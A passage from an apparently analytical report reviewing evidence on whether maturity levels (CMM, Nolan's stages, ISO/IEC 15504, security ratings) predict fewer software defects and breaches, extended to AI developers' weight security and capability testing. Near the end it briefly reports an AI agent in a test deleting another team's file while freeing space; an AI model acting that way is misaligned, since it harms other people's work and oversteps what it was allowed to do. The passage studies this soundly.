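Dekleva and Drehmer's good fit does not necessarily contradict this. They used an earlier questionnaire, and their sample of about 40 might have been too small to reveal moderate departures from a single scale. It is also quite possible that well-run organisations tend to do more of everything, even though particular skills still vary independently of that general tendency. A level would then indicate an organisation's general discipline fairly well, but not its ability in any one skill. This seems the most likely explanation of the software evidence, though none of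 these studies was designed to test it.

High internal consistency can make a questionnaire look more unified than it is. The usual measure, Cronbach's alpha, is close to 1 when the answers vary together. Fusaro and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the full set of 85 questions in the 1987 questionnaire, above the 0.9 they treat as the minimum for important decisions. But alpha assumes a single dimension and can't establish that there is one. If 40 questions form two uncorrelated halves of 20, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between any two questions in the same half, alpha is 0.93 even though the total score combines two unrelated things.

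The groupings within a level may be wrong too. Gren, Torkar and Feldt (2019), in *Towards a Quantitative Measurement of Agility*, tested level 1 of the Agile Adoption Framework, a five-level ladder. They gave its 29 questions for developers to 45 employees at two large American companies. The answers formed five groups that differed from the framework's categories, among them open communication and honest feedback to management, but many questions were related to more than one group. Gren and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small for this kind of analysis and want an independent study to confirm the new groups.

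In their pilot at Volvo Logistics, teams couldn't tell whether a high score for planning was good or bad, because they had learned to plan less rigidly as they became more agile. Gren and colleagues reworded the question to ask about plans for deliverables. Under the original wording, more planning always counted as progress, which was wrong for these teams.

### What happened to Nolan's stages

Nolan's stage hypothesis had the same problem years before the CMM, and far more researchers tested it. The budgets Nolan studied seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then levelling off, and he used the turning points as the boundaries of his four stages. In initiation, a firm introduces computers. In contagion, their use spreads and costs rise out of control. In control, managers impose restrictions, often too strict. In integration, they loosen the restrictions enough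 for people to use computers well at a reasonable cost.

In 1973 Nolan thought that no organisation had reached integration yet, but that some soon would and their costs would then grow more slowly. King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, recount that Gibson and Nolan turned the stages into a tool for managers in a 1974 article and reported that some organisations had reached the last one. But by 1979 computing costs were still rising fast. Nolan attributed this to new technology and new knowledge, extended the model to six stages, and called it "a generic and empirically supported theory". King and Kraemer object that he rewrote the premises to accommodate a failed prediction.

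They also doubt that a budget can stand in for a firm's strategy, management practices and technology all at once. Other researchers' evidence was mostly unfavourable. Lucas and Sutton found that computing budgets in Californian local governments tended to grow in a straight line. Goldstein and McCririck studied 273 organisations and did not find the more formal data administration that Nolan predicted for mature departments.

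King and Kraemer had studied 56 cities in ten countries and found that those with the most "mature" computing policies also had the most problems with computing. They suggest that these cities may not have refined their policies enough, or that Nolan was too optimistic about how well organisations learn. A third possibility is that cities with serious problems adopted stricter policies in response, much as firms do in Nolan's control stage. In that case the policies might have been helping, but ranking the cities by their policies would still have put the most troubled ones at the top.

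Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, tested the benchmarks Nolan had set for each stage. Individual benchmarks were related to particular management issues, but the full set did not confirm the stages. Mahmood and Becker (1985), in *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems*, found a significant relationship between the benchmarks and user satisfaction. The benchmarks evidently measured something real, but it was a mistake to assume that they rose together and could therefore be replaced by a single stage number.

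*A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (Benbasat et al., 1984) reviewed seven empirical studies and concluded that they cast considerable doubt on Nolan's stage model. *Maturity Models in Information Systems Research* (Poeppelbuss et al., 2011) reports that Nolan's work influenced several other maturity models despite the criticism.

### Do assessors agree?

Even a ladder with a sound order is no use if the level depends on who does the assessment. Software researchers studied this problem in the trials of ISO/IEC 15504 by splitting assessment teams into groups that attended the same interviews and read the same documents. Each group rated the processes separately on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".

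Two groups will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two groups agree on 70% of ratings and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. El Emam and Goldenson report that a quarter of the assessed processes had a kappa of 0.44 or less, half had 0.62 or less, and a quarter had more than 0.78. By a benchmark used for doctors' diagnoses, values under 0.40 are poor and values over 0.75 are excellent, so agreement was better than poor for most of the processes. The standard kappa also counts a one-point disagreement the same as a three-point one, so some of the low values may reflect many one-point disagreements.

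These figures probably overstate how well two separate assessments would agree, because the groups shared their evidence. Independent teams would choose their own interviews and documents, and the AgentStripes trial suggests that this choice can matter more than the choice of judge. El Emam and Goldenson warn that a buyer who ignores such errors may penalise a supplier for a difference due to chance.

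Agreement between assessors also doesn't show that a ladder measures only one thing. Two teams might agree perfectly on how to rate a company's code reviews and its handling of subcontractors, and there could still be no good reason to combine the two ratings.

### Two AI developers with the same rating

Suppose an assessor rates two invented AI developers, Tarrant and Selby, from 1 to 5 in four areas. One area is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Another is dangerous-capability testing, which checks, for example, whether a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

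| Area | Tarrant | Selby |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 1 | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability testing | 5 | 1 |
| Incident response | 3 | 3 |
| Staff training | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Level if every area must pass | 1 | 1 |

Both ways of combining the ratings produce a tie, but the companies face very different risks. Tarrant's tests might show that its new model gives real help with biological weapons. Tarrant can train the model to refuse such requests, but someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. Selby would probably prevent the theft, but it might release an equally dangerous model to the public without knowing what the model can do.

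Tarrant's excellent testing does not make up for its poor security. If anything, a worrying test result shows that security matters more than Tarrant had thought. The most useful next step also differs by company, and neither the average nor the level identifies it.

The Rasch model would not separate Tarrant and Selby either. If each has half the practices on the same list, they get the same value of a, because the estimate depends only on how many practices a company has, not which ones. The fit statistics might flag both companies as unusual, but someone would still have to look at the individual answers to find out that one has a security problem and the other a testing problem.

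### Would a profile solve the problem?

Supporters of continuous models can reply that nobody should have combined the ratings. A profile shows Tarrant's 1 for security and Selby's 1 for testing. The reply is right for this example, and it is a strong reason to prefer a profile to a single level.

But each row still has its own levels, and those can mix several qualities too. ISO/IEC 15504, a continuous model, rates every process on the same capability scale. El Emam found two dimensions within that scale, as El Emam and Goldenson report. The attributes of levels 1 to 3 concern whether people carry out and manage the process properly, and those of levels 4 and 5 concern whether they measure and control it with numbers. In weight security, one developer might have detailed statistics on weak access controls, while another has strong controls and hardly any statistics. A single number for weight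 security hides that difference, just as an overall level hides the difference between Tarrant and Selby.

A profile also contains more ratings that can be wrong. If each of ten ratings has a 20% chance of being off by a level, and the errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one is off. A company that puts all its effort into its lowest score may be responding to an assessor's mistake. A profile is also easy to turn back into a single number. El Emam and Goldenson note that this is possible in principle, and buyers choosing between ten suppliers will be tempted to do it.

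Buyers and regulators can avoid most of the trouble by using only the order within each row. They can set a minimum for each area, such as level 4 for weight security and level 4 for testing, without assuming that the two 4s are equal or that the steps are the same size. They can also rank one developer above another when it scores at least as high in every area and higher in one. A developer with 5s for both security and testing, and 3s elsewhere, ranks above both Tarrant and Selby. This method can't rank Tarrant against Selby. To choose between them, a regulator has to judge whether theft or an untested release is the greater danger for the models these companies have. Finding out whether companies with higher ratings have fewer failures requires evidence about outcomes.

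## Monotonic improvement: do failures fall as software organisations climb?

Software engineering has the best evidence on this question. Software teams routinely log their defects, and many worked in organisations with a CMM level, so researchers could test how well the levels predicted defects (their predictive validity). Most studies found fewer defects at higher levels. But much of the best evidence comes from one firm, and the size of the benefit depended on the kind of project.

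### One firm's products

Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, studied 30 products from a large IT firm to find out whether better quality requires more time and effort. Products built at higher CMM levels had better quality. Working at a higher level took extra effort, but the better quality saved more effort than that, so overall these products took less work and had shorter schedules.

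*Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) found that a 1% rise in maturity went with a 1.589% rise in quality. *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), an earlier analysis of 30 products, found that a 1% rise in quality cut development time by 0.45% and effort by 0.61%, mainly because teams had less work to redo. The savings in supporting activities such as management, quality assurance and computer operations were even larger.

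Maturity levels show only an order, so a percentage rise in maturity is hard to interpret. If the level numbers are treated as quantities, moving from level 1 to 2 is a 100% rise and moving from level 4 to 5 is a 25% rise. Quality would then triple on the first step (2^1.589 = 3.0) and improve by 43% on the last (1.25^1.589 = 1.43). Both figures depend on how the levels are numbered, so the finding that quality rose with the level is much safer than any estimate of how much it improves with each step.

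Harter and Slaughter (*Process Maturity and Software Quality*, 2000) followed 33 products through development, customer acceptance and everyday use. Higher maturity was associated with better quality at each stage, and products that were good at one stage tended to be good at the next. Harter and Slaughter conclude that teams have to design quality in, because they can't add it by testing at the end. The direct effect of maturity was least certain for software already in use, where one of the two estimates narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

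### Did the serious defects fall too?

A misspelt label and a system crash each count as one defect, so a falling total doesn't show that serious failures are falling. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012), examined 7,545 defects from a 7.7-million-line inventory system. The company that built the system worked on it for 20 years and rose from CMM level 1 to level 5 in that time. Outside teams assessed the company's level, and the company and its customer checked each other's defect records. Severe defects crashed the system or made a function fail, and the rest were minor or cosmetic.

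The team fitted a statistical model that gives the probability that a defect, once somebody has found it, is severe. The model takes account of each project's size, its complexity and how ambiguous its requirements were. For an average project it gives these shares of severe defects:

| When the defect came to light | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer accepted the software | 64% | 61% | 58% | 56% | 53% |
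| In everyday use | 80% | 68% | 54% | 39% | 26% |

The second row is the most encouraging result in the software literature because it concerns the failures that users meet. However, it measures the share of user-reported defects that are severe, which can fall even if the number of severe defects doesn't. Suppose users report 40 severe defects and 10 minor ones. If they later report 40 severe defects and 114 minor ones, the severe share falls from 80% to 26%. This explanation is unlikely because the other studies found fewer defects overall at higher levels, but the paper doesn't give the number of severe defects at each level.

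The figures for the highest levels also rest on less data than the table suggests, since they come from a fitted curve. At least half of the defects found before acceptance came from software built at level 2 or below, and the paper mentions no period when assessors rated the company at level 4.

The result for defects found before acceptance is fragile. In the raw data, the correlation between maturity level and severity is practically zero (−0.009). The effect becomes statistically significant only when the model lets the benefit of maturity vary with size, complexity and ambiguity. That adjustment may be reasonable, since the company's later projects were more complex, which could have hidden a real benefit. But the conclusion depends on the model having adjusted correctly. For defects found in everyday use, the raw data already show the severe share falling as the level rises.

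The company's level also mostly rose over the 20 years, so anything else that improved in that time could produce the same pattern. Harter and colleagues found that team experience, staff turnover, team size and the number of releases made no significant difference, and the programming language stayed the same throughout. The level fell only once, from 3 to 2 in year 13, and recovered the next year. One brief dip is too little to separate the effect of the level from the effect of time.

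Each of these four papers describes software from a single company. Three mention a systems integration division, and two of those describe what it was building, a planning system in one paper and an inventory system in the other. The four papers are probably repeated studies of one case, so their agreement is weaker support than four independent results would be.

### When the requirements are unclear

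The benefit varied from project to project. The table compares the severe shares at level 1 and level 5 for different kinds of project.

| Kind of project | Before acceptance, level 1 to level 5 | In everyday use, level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 58% to 61% | 79% to 33% |
| Large | 69% to 44% | 81% to 20% |
| Simple | 61% to 60% | 77% to 37% |
| Complex | 66% to 45% | 83% to 17% |
| Clear requirements | 64% to 47% | 78% to 24% |
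| Ambiguous requirements | 63% to 59% | 82% to 29% |

Large and complex projects gained the most, which fits the idea that formal processes help people coordinate. Small projects gained nothing before acceptance, and their share of severe failures rose slightly, a small exception to monotonic improvement.

The company and its customer rated the ambiguity of requirements from 1, where the programmers were the users, to 5, where requirements were ambiguous, incomplete and changing rapidly. Between maturity levels 1 and 5, the share of defects found before acceptance that were severe fell by 17 percentage points when requirements were clear, but by only four when they were ambiguous. This is probably because a review compares the software with the written requirements. If a requirement is missing or wrong, reviewers can follow every step of the process carefully and still approve software that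 does the wrong thing.

The model's coefficients imply that the "ambiguous" projects in the table were only about 0.6 of a point more ambiguous than the "clear" ones on the five-point scale. The coefficients also imply that the benefit of maturity before acceptance disappears about half a point above average ambiguity. A full point above average, the severe share would rise with maturity, from about 62% at level 1 to 73% at level 5. Few projects were that ambiguous, so this last result is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong, but it suggests that the table understates how much clear requirements matter.

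In everyday use, however, the share of defects that were severe fell steeply as maturity rose, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between clear and ambiguous requirements. Harter and colleagues suggest that the quality built in during earlier stages may outweigh the effect of ambiguity by then. Alternatively, users and programmers may have cleared up the worst misunderstandings during acceptance testing. Either way, the limit on the benefit has been shown for defects found during development but not for failures in use.

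### Hewlett-Packard's uneven progress

Hewlett-Packard's experience suggests the opposite about severity. The company set out to cut both the density of defects in its released software and the number of critical and serious defects tenfold in five years. Harter and colleagues, citing a 1997 book by Robert Grady, report that after nine years density had fallen sixfold but critical and serious defects only 2.5-fold.

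If both figures describe the same amount of code, severe defects became a larger share of the total. A product that once had 600 defects, 100 of them severe, would now have 100 defects, 40 of them severe. Users would be better off, but a manager who looked only at the total would overestimate the improvement, because total defects would have fallen by a factor of 6 and severe defects by a factor of only 2.5.

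The two figures may not be comparable, though. Density is defects per line, while the goal for severe defects was a total. If the company's code doubled in those nine years, a 2.5-fold fall in the number of severe defects would be a fivefold fall per line, close to the sixfold fall for all defects. Hewlett-Packard was also following its own improvement programme, so its results don't directly test the CMM's levels, but they show why a study of maturity should report severe failures separately.

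### Motorola's estimate for each level

The best-known estimate of the benefit of moving up a maturity level comes from Motorola's Government Electronics Division, where about 350 engineers developed software. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared 34 projects there at different levels.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
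| Number of projects | 3 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Defects per million lines | No figure | 890 | 411 | 205 | 126 |
| Speed compared with an older project | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Productivity (level 2 = 1) | No figure | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

(The lines are "assembly-equivalent" lines, a unit that makes programs in different languages comparable.)

Diaz and Sligo conclude that each level roughly halves defects. Defects fell by factors of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.6, so the last step helped least. Speed and productivity got worse at level 3. Diaz and Sligo blame the large number of new practices that staff have to absorb at once, and they call level 3 the least beneficial goal for an organisation. A company that climbed from level 2 to level 3 and then stopped could therefore end up slower, although with fewer defects.

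They also estimate the financial return. A typical project would have 445 defects at level 2 and 63 at level 5. If each defect takes 16 hours and $1,600 to fix, level 5 would save $611,200 in rework for a $90,180 investment in process improvement. But that investment figure covers mainly improvement staff, planning and working groups, and leaves out the hours engineers spend on peer reviews.

These figures have several weaknesses. Each project assessed its own level by scoring its activities from 1 to 10. Motorola was also running separate programmes to improve quality and speed, and Diaz and Sligo say that the gains are not entirely due to the levels. The defects in the table are problems that slipped from one phase of development into the next, not failures that customers experienced.

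Most of the projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for this by counting only the completed share of the code, but late testing often exposes problems that earlier phases missed. Motorola was also trying to start all new projects at level 5. If the level 5 projects were newer than the others, there had been less time to find their defects, and the table would exaggerate the benefit of the top level.

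### Projects at the top level

Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects from four outsourcing companies at CMM level 5, the top of the ladder. They tested whether effort, development time and defects depended on the software's size and complexity, schedule pressure, staff ability, the quality of the requirements and several other factors. Only size had a significant effect. They infer that mature processes make the other factors matter less, so results become more uniform.

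The study can't establish this, because it included no projects from lower levels. The effect of staff ability might have been equally hard to detect in 37 projects at level 2. The companies also chose which projects to submit, and supervisors rated their own teams. Requirements were unusually stable, with an average of only seven changes after the customer agreed to them, so the study provides little evidence about projects where nobody is sure what the software should do.

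Its predictions of defects were also off by about 49% on average, compared with about 12% for effort and time. For a program of 100,000 lines, the model predicts about 16 defects in the first three months of use. A buyer who knew the program's size and that the supplier was at level 5 would still be quite unsure how many defects to expect, and the study doesn't cover how severe they would be.

### What the wider literature adds

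In most studies of other organisations, higher levels went with better results. El Emam and Goldenson review research on US Air Force contracts, which found that more mature contractors came closer to their planned costs and schedules. In a survey of organisations assessed against the CMM, those at higher levels more often reported good product quality, productivity and staff morale, but were not significantly better at keeping to budgets. A study of 15 projects within one organisation found differences in the expected direction but no strong evidence of an effect.

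Firms that fail to improve rarely publish their results, so case studies are mostly success stories. Firms at low levels often have no results to publish, because they don't record defects or effort reliably. Some researchers have filled the gap with estimates. Capers Jones reported 90% fewer defects at the top of another ladder than at the bottom. But he asked staff to reconstruct missing effort data from memory, and estimated missing defect counts from similar companies that had recorded theirs.

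The evidence on small organisations is weak and contradictory. Trials of the ISO/IEC 15504 standard linked better processes to better project performance mainly in organisations with more than 50 IT staff. Other studies found that size made no difference, and an older one found that standard processes helped small organisations but not large ones. So a ten-person company can't safely assume it will get the results Motorola reported.

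There are also signs of diminishing returns. In two studies that El Emam and Goldenson review, defects and effort fell quickly as processes improved from a low starting point, then more slowly. Harter and colleagues found in 1998 that each new improvement raised quality by less than the one before. Some slowing is unavoidable, because a product can't have fewer than zero defects. But in the inventory system, the severe share in everyday use fell by 12 to 15 percentage points at every step. So the top levels may still be worth the trouble, especially where the remaining defects are dangerous.

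None of the studies in El Emam and Goldenson's 1999 review shows that higher maturity caused the better results. Well-managed firms may find it easier both to climb the ladder and to write good software. Later work did little to rule this out. Unterkalmsteiner, Gorschek and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Measurement of Software Process Improvement*, reviewed 148 papers published between 1991 and 2008 and found that 49% relied on comparing results before and after a change. Few of the papers addressed other things that might have changed in the meantime, such as staff, tools or the difficulty of the projects.

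### Bach's objection: good people

In *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994), James Bach, who had worked at the software company Borland, questioned where the model's claims about good practice came from. El Emam and Goldenson quote his rival explanation, that projects succeed only through the "heroic efforts of a dedicated team". On this view, a firm with excellent programmers will do well whatever its maturity level, and procedures can't make up for poor programmers. Curtis replied in *A Mature View of the CMM* that Bach's criticism rested on misconceptions, some of which Curtis himself had shared when he first read Humphrey.

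Bach accepted some uses of the CMM. In his introduction to Bamberger (1997), an article by a practitioner who used the model, Bach called the CMM an oversimplification that gives dangerous advice to people who don't already understand software development. But he admired how Bamberger drew on the useful parts and ignored the rest. This supports Bach's main point, because it suggests that the user's judgement matters more than the maturity level.

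Mark Paulk, one of the CMM's designers, later compared the effects of skill and process directly in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005). He used records from courses in which programmers adopted increasingly disciplined methods, such as reviewing their own designs and code. Both ability and discipline affected quality. The best quarter of programmers improved more than twofold and the worst quarter more than fourfold. If a strong programmer began with 20 defects in a given amount of code and a weak one with 80, exactly twofold and fourfold improvements would leave them with 10 and 20. Process would have narrowed the gap, but the weaker programmer would still have twice as many defects.

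The programmers also gained practice during the courses, which may explain part of the improvement. And people who do unusually badly at first tend to do better next time whatever they are taught, so the fourfold figure may be too high. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that only skill matters.

A weaker version of Bach's objection still holds. A company may hire better people as it climbs, and we would then credit their work to its level. The inventory study checked for team experience, but Paulk found that years of experience had no significant effect on quality and were a poor substitute for measuring ability. The check therefore doesn't rule out that the company's programmers were better by the time it reached level 5.

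### From software to AI

None of these studies examined companies that train AI models. Anyone who uses them to argue that a higher maturity level will make an AI developer safer is making an inference, and it needs three premises:

- The practices reduce known kinds of failure.
- Those are the kinds of failure that matter.
- The developer can write down what the system is required to do.

The software evidence supports the claim about known failures reasonably well, despite the doubts about cause. It should apply best to the ordinary software that AI developers write, such as code that controls access to model weights or logs an agent's actions. Peer review was designed to catch the kind of programming mistakes that occur in such code.

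It is less clear whether these are the failures that matter. In the inventory study, severe defects seem to have become a smaller share of the total as the company matured, while at Hewlett-Packard they seem to have become a larger share. In both cases the severe defects were software that crashed or did not work. An AI model can cause serious harm while working well, for instance by competently helping someone make a biological weapon. Averages over thousands of defects are also weak evidence about a disaster that might happen only once.

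The software studies mostly took place where the requirements could already be written down, so they don't show that an AI model's requirements can be. Often they can't. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's test did free up space, as it was supposed to. A developer can then add a rule against deleting files that other people are using, but nobody can list every such rule in advance. Reviewing the code wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the agent's behaviour came largely from training, not from code that a programmer wrote.

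Supporters of maturity levels can fairly point out that, once the inventory system was in use, projects with unclear requirements had gained about as much from a higher level as projects with clear ones. This is a reason not to dismiss the software evidence. But users of an inventory system can tell when it shows the wrong number of parts. Experts may disagree about whether a detailed answer to a biology question is useful teaching or dangerous help, and a wrong decision may go unnoticed until someone misuses the answer.

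A CMM-style level is therefore probably a better guide to a developer's ordinary software than to how its models behave. Even for ordinary software, the evidence comes mainly from defects found in testing or use, but the code that protects model weights also has to withstand deliberate attacks.

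## Levels against attackers who adapt: the cybersecurity evidence

Unlike programming mistakes, attackers adapt to defences. A practice that stops most attacks this year may stop fewer next year, but the company still gets full credit for it. An attacker who can choose where to strike will also look for the weakest point, so strong practices elsewhere may not help.

Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, may be losing value in this way. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that nearly every organisation now uses it, so it is now a weaker sign that an organisation is safer than others. That would happen even if it worked as well as ever, because few organisations without it are left for comparison. But the type of authentication now matters too, and organisations do better with versions that resist phishing, in which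 an attacker tricks someone into giving away their log-in details.

Phishing has also changed. Phishing by telephone rose 442% in 2024, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* from NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators. A company that had trained its staff only to spot suspicious emails would have lost some of its protection that year without any drop in its maturity score.

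### How one weak point defeats a good average

Suppose attackers can reach two invented companies, Calder and Wray, by five routes. The table gives the chance that each company blocks an attempt.

| Route | Calder | Wray |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 90% | 99% |
| Remote log-in | 90% | 99% |
| Office computers | 90% | 99% |
| Cloud storage | 90% | 99% |
| A supplier's access | 90% | 54% |
| Average | 90% | 90% |

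The averages are equal, but the chance of a break-in depends on how the attacker behaves. (The second row assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently.)

| What the attacker does | Break-in at Calder | Break-in at Wray |
|---|---|---|
| Tries one route at random | 10% | 10% |
| Tries all five routes | 41% | 48% |
| Finds the weakest route and tries only that | 10% | 46% |

The average is accurate only for an attacker who picks a route at random. Relying on it can also lead Wray to spend its money badly. Making its four strong routes perfect would raise the average to 90.8%, but an attacker who knew about the supplier would still get in 46% of the time.

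The arrangement of the defences also matters. If the five were layers that an attacker had to break one after another, Wray would be about 2,000 times safer than Calder, because four of its layers are so strong. An assessor who records only the five scores can't tell which company is safer.

The CMM's rule that an organisation must pass every area works better here than averaging scores across areas, because Wray would fail on its supplier's access. But the rule helps only if the assessor's list includes supplier access, and attackers have good reason to look for routes missing from that list.

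### Why breached companies can look better protected

Comparing breach rates at companies with higher and lower security levels can easily give a misleading picture of whether the levels work, because companies often improve their security after an attack. Attackers also prefer large, rich companies, which can afford more security.

Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, directly observed how organisations reacted to attacks. They matched 102 US organisations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with organisations of similar size in the same industry that had not disclosed one. They then counted how many of five security functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) each had products for. In 2018 the two groups had almost identical averages, 1.54 and 1.51. By 2022 the attacked group's average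 had risen to 2.42, and the other group's to only 1.93. Someone who saw only the 2022 figures might conclude that broader security attracts ransomware.

If broader coverage protected companies well, those about to suffer attacks should have had less of it in the 2018 figures, and they didn't. But the sample is too small to rule out a difference of about a quarter of a function, and a company may own a product without using it properly.

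Better monitoring distorts the comparison too. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions, and one notices eight while the other notices two, the more careful company will report four times as many. S&P Global (2026), which sells company ratings, scored the security management of 11,765 public companies from 0 to 100. On average, companies that disclosed at least one breach scored higher than those that reported having none, and companies that didn't disclose whether they had been breached scored lowest. The score depends on what companies disclose, so part of this pattern reflects openness, and S&P Global warns against treating the pattern as cause and effect.

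Other simple comparisons find the opposite. In a study described by Security Magazine, organisations that prevented breaches ranked higher on NIST's cybersecurity framework. Neither result is much evidence of whether the security works unless we also know when each organisation improved its security and how well it detects attacks.

### The Israeli survey

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) is the most serious attempt to solve the timing problem. It uses a government survey from 2020 and 2021 of Israeli businesses with more than ten employees, excluding those in agriculture, finance, education and health. The law required firms to respond, and 2,020 of the 2,500 selected did.

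The survey asked firms which of 20 security controls they used. Six were basic: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption, and software that the manufacturer still supports. It also asked whether they had needed to handle any attack in the past 12 months, and 46% of the group that the team analysed had.

In a simple comparison adjusted for size, industry and internet use, firms with more controls had handled more attacks. To tell whether controls protected firms or firms added controls after being attacked, the team needed an instrumental variable, something that led some firms to adopt controls before the year in question but didn't affect attacks in any other way. They chose a directive on cyber defence that the Israeli government had issued in June 2017. Among the 993 firms that knew about the directive, the team compared the 384 that said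 they had fully implemented it with the 609 that had not.

After the same adjustments, the firms that had implemented the directive used 1.24 more controls on average and were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have handled an attack. If the extra controls explain the whole gap, each one lowers the chance of having handled an attack by about 4.7 percentage points (5.8/1.24).

| Change in the chance of having handled an attack | Simple comparison | With the instrumental variable |
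|---|---|---|
| One more control | +2.3 points | −4.7 points |
| All six basic controls | +9.5 points | −37.9 points |

For the firms most at risk (large, with high revenue, online sales and cloud services), having all six basic controls cut the estimated chance from 80% to 42%, and having 18 controls instead of 13 cut it from 81% to 58%. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because firms with all six basic controls had 18 controls on average and the rest had 13. The estimated reductions still differ, at 38 and 23 percentage points, so the exact size of the effect is quite uncertain.

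Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The p-value is 0.09, which misses the usual 5% threshold, though Gandal and colleagues point out that the result passes in a one-sided test. The 95% confidence interval for one more control ranges from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about one.

The method also works only if the directive affects attacks solely through the controls. Gandal and colleagues treat implementing the directive as a sign that a firm is vigilant. But a vigilant firm probably also configures its systems carefully and removes old accounts promptly, and the calculation would attribute those benefits to the controls. Among firms that had all six basic controls, 47% of those that had implemented the directive had handled an attack, compared with 65% of the others. The team attributes this gap to the first group adopting the controls earlier, but better use of the same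 controls would explain it equally well.

The estimates could also be wrong in the other direction. Some firms may have implemented the directive because they had been attacked, which would make the controls look less useful than they are. The team argues that this error is more likely than the first, and that its estimates are therefore cautious. Both errors could be present, and we can't tell from the survey which is larger.

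The survey counted attempted as well as successful attacks, and only about 10% of the firms that handled an attack reported any harm. The study is therefore decent evidence that adopting more controls reduces the number of attacks a firm must handle, but weak evidence about serious breaches. It also doesn't test maturity levels, because the team counted controls without ordering them.

### Evidence for single controls

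Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, compares the answers that thousands of organisations give to its security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Few researchers can get this data. But Marsh McLennan also earns money by advising companies on security controls, so it has an interest in finding that these controls work.

Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. Each additional 25% of laptops and workstations covered by software that watches for signs of intrusion was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, full coverage would be associated with a fall of about a third. Organisations using authentication that resists phishing were 9% less likely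 to suffer a breach than those using authentication that doesn't.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, an earlier report from 2023, Marsh McLennan divided the rate of claims and reported incidents among organisations without each control by the rate among those with it. A ratio above 1 favours the control. Automatically enforcing secure settings on computers had the highest ratio, 5.58. However, 96% of organisations did this, so the ratio depends on the few that didn't, and those may have been badly run in other ways.

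The figures for patching (installing fixes for known weaknesses) suggest that some controls are partly signs of a well-run department. Patching critical weaknesses within a week had a ratio of 1.57. Patching the next most serious group within a week had a higher ratio, 2.19, and only 24% of organisations aimed to do it, compared with 53% for critical weaknesses. An organisation that patches even the less serious weaknesses that quickly is probably careful about many other things, and the ratio includes the effects of those too.

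Results also depended heavily on how widely organisations required multi-factor authentication. Those that required it for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't (a ratio of 0.85), as did those that required it for critical data (0.84). But organisations that required it for both and for remote log-ins had fewer incidents than those that didn't (1.44). A questionnaire that records only whether a company has multi-factor authentication would not capture this difference.

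Findings like these can help a company decide what to buy, though they may not reflect cause and effect. They don't show that a company at level 4 is safer than one at level 3. Apart from the questions on authentication, Marsh McLennan considered each control separately, so its ratios can't show whether controls work better together or whether companies should adopt them in a particular order.

### Do overall scores predict breaches?

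The best-studied overall scores come from security rating firms such as Bitsight, which observe a company's systems from outside. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, used Bitsight's data on nearly 37,000 organisations to study which measurements correlated with botnet infections, in which an attacker secretly takes control of computers. They argue that maturity audits and questionnaires lack objectivity and may miss current threats, though Jacobs worked for Bitsight, which sells an alternative. Bitsight's *The impact of cyber security management practices* (2023) reports a strong relationship between the quality of a firm's practices and the probability of a reported incident. Jercich's *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings* describes a study by Sung Choi and Eric Johnson in which hospitals with low ratings were more likely to suffer a data breach.

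Some of this success may be circular. *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations* (Doś, Flori and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bitsight's rating includes compromised systems and past incidents as well as security practices. If some companies are breached repeatedly, a rating that includes their earlier breaches will predict later ones even if it measures their practices badly. Such predictions may be good enough for an insurer setting a price, but they are not evidence for a maturity ladder, which rates a company's practices and sets out what to adopt next.

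Evidence on formal assessments is much thinner. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators which found that certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, had mixed effects on technical security. RAND's *Measuring cyber resilience at organisational level* identified 18 ways of measuring resilience for the Dutch government, but the government still lacks a systematic view of whether resilience is improving.

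*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends that researchers always compare a maturity assessment with an independent measure of results. It calls a level that correlates with nothing observable "a description of documentation, not of capability".

### Security adopted for show

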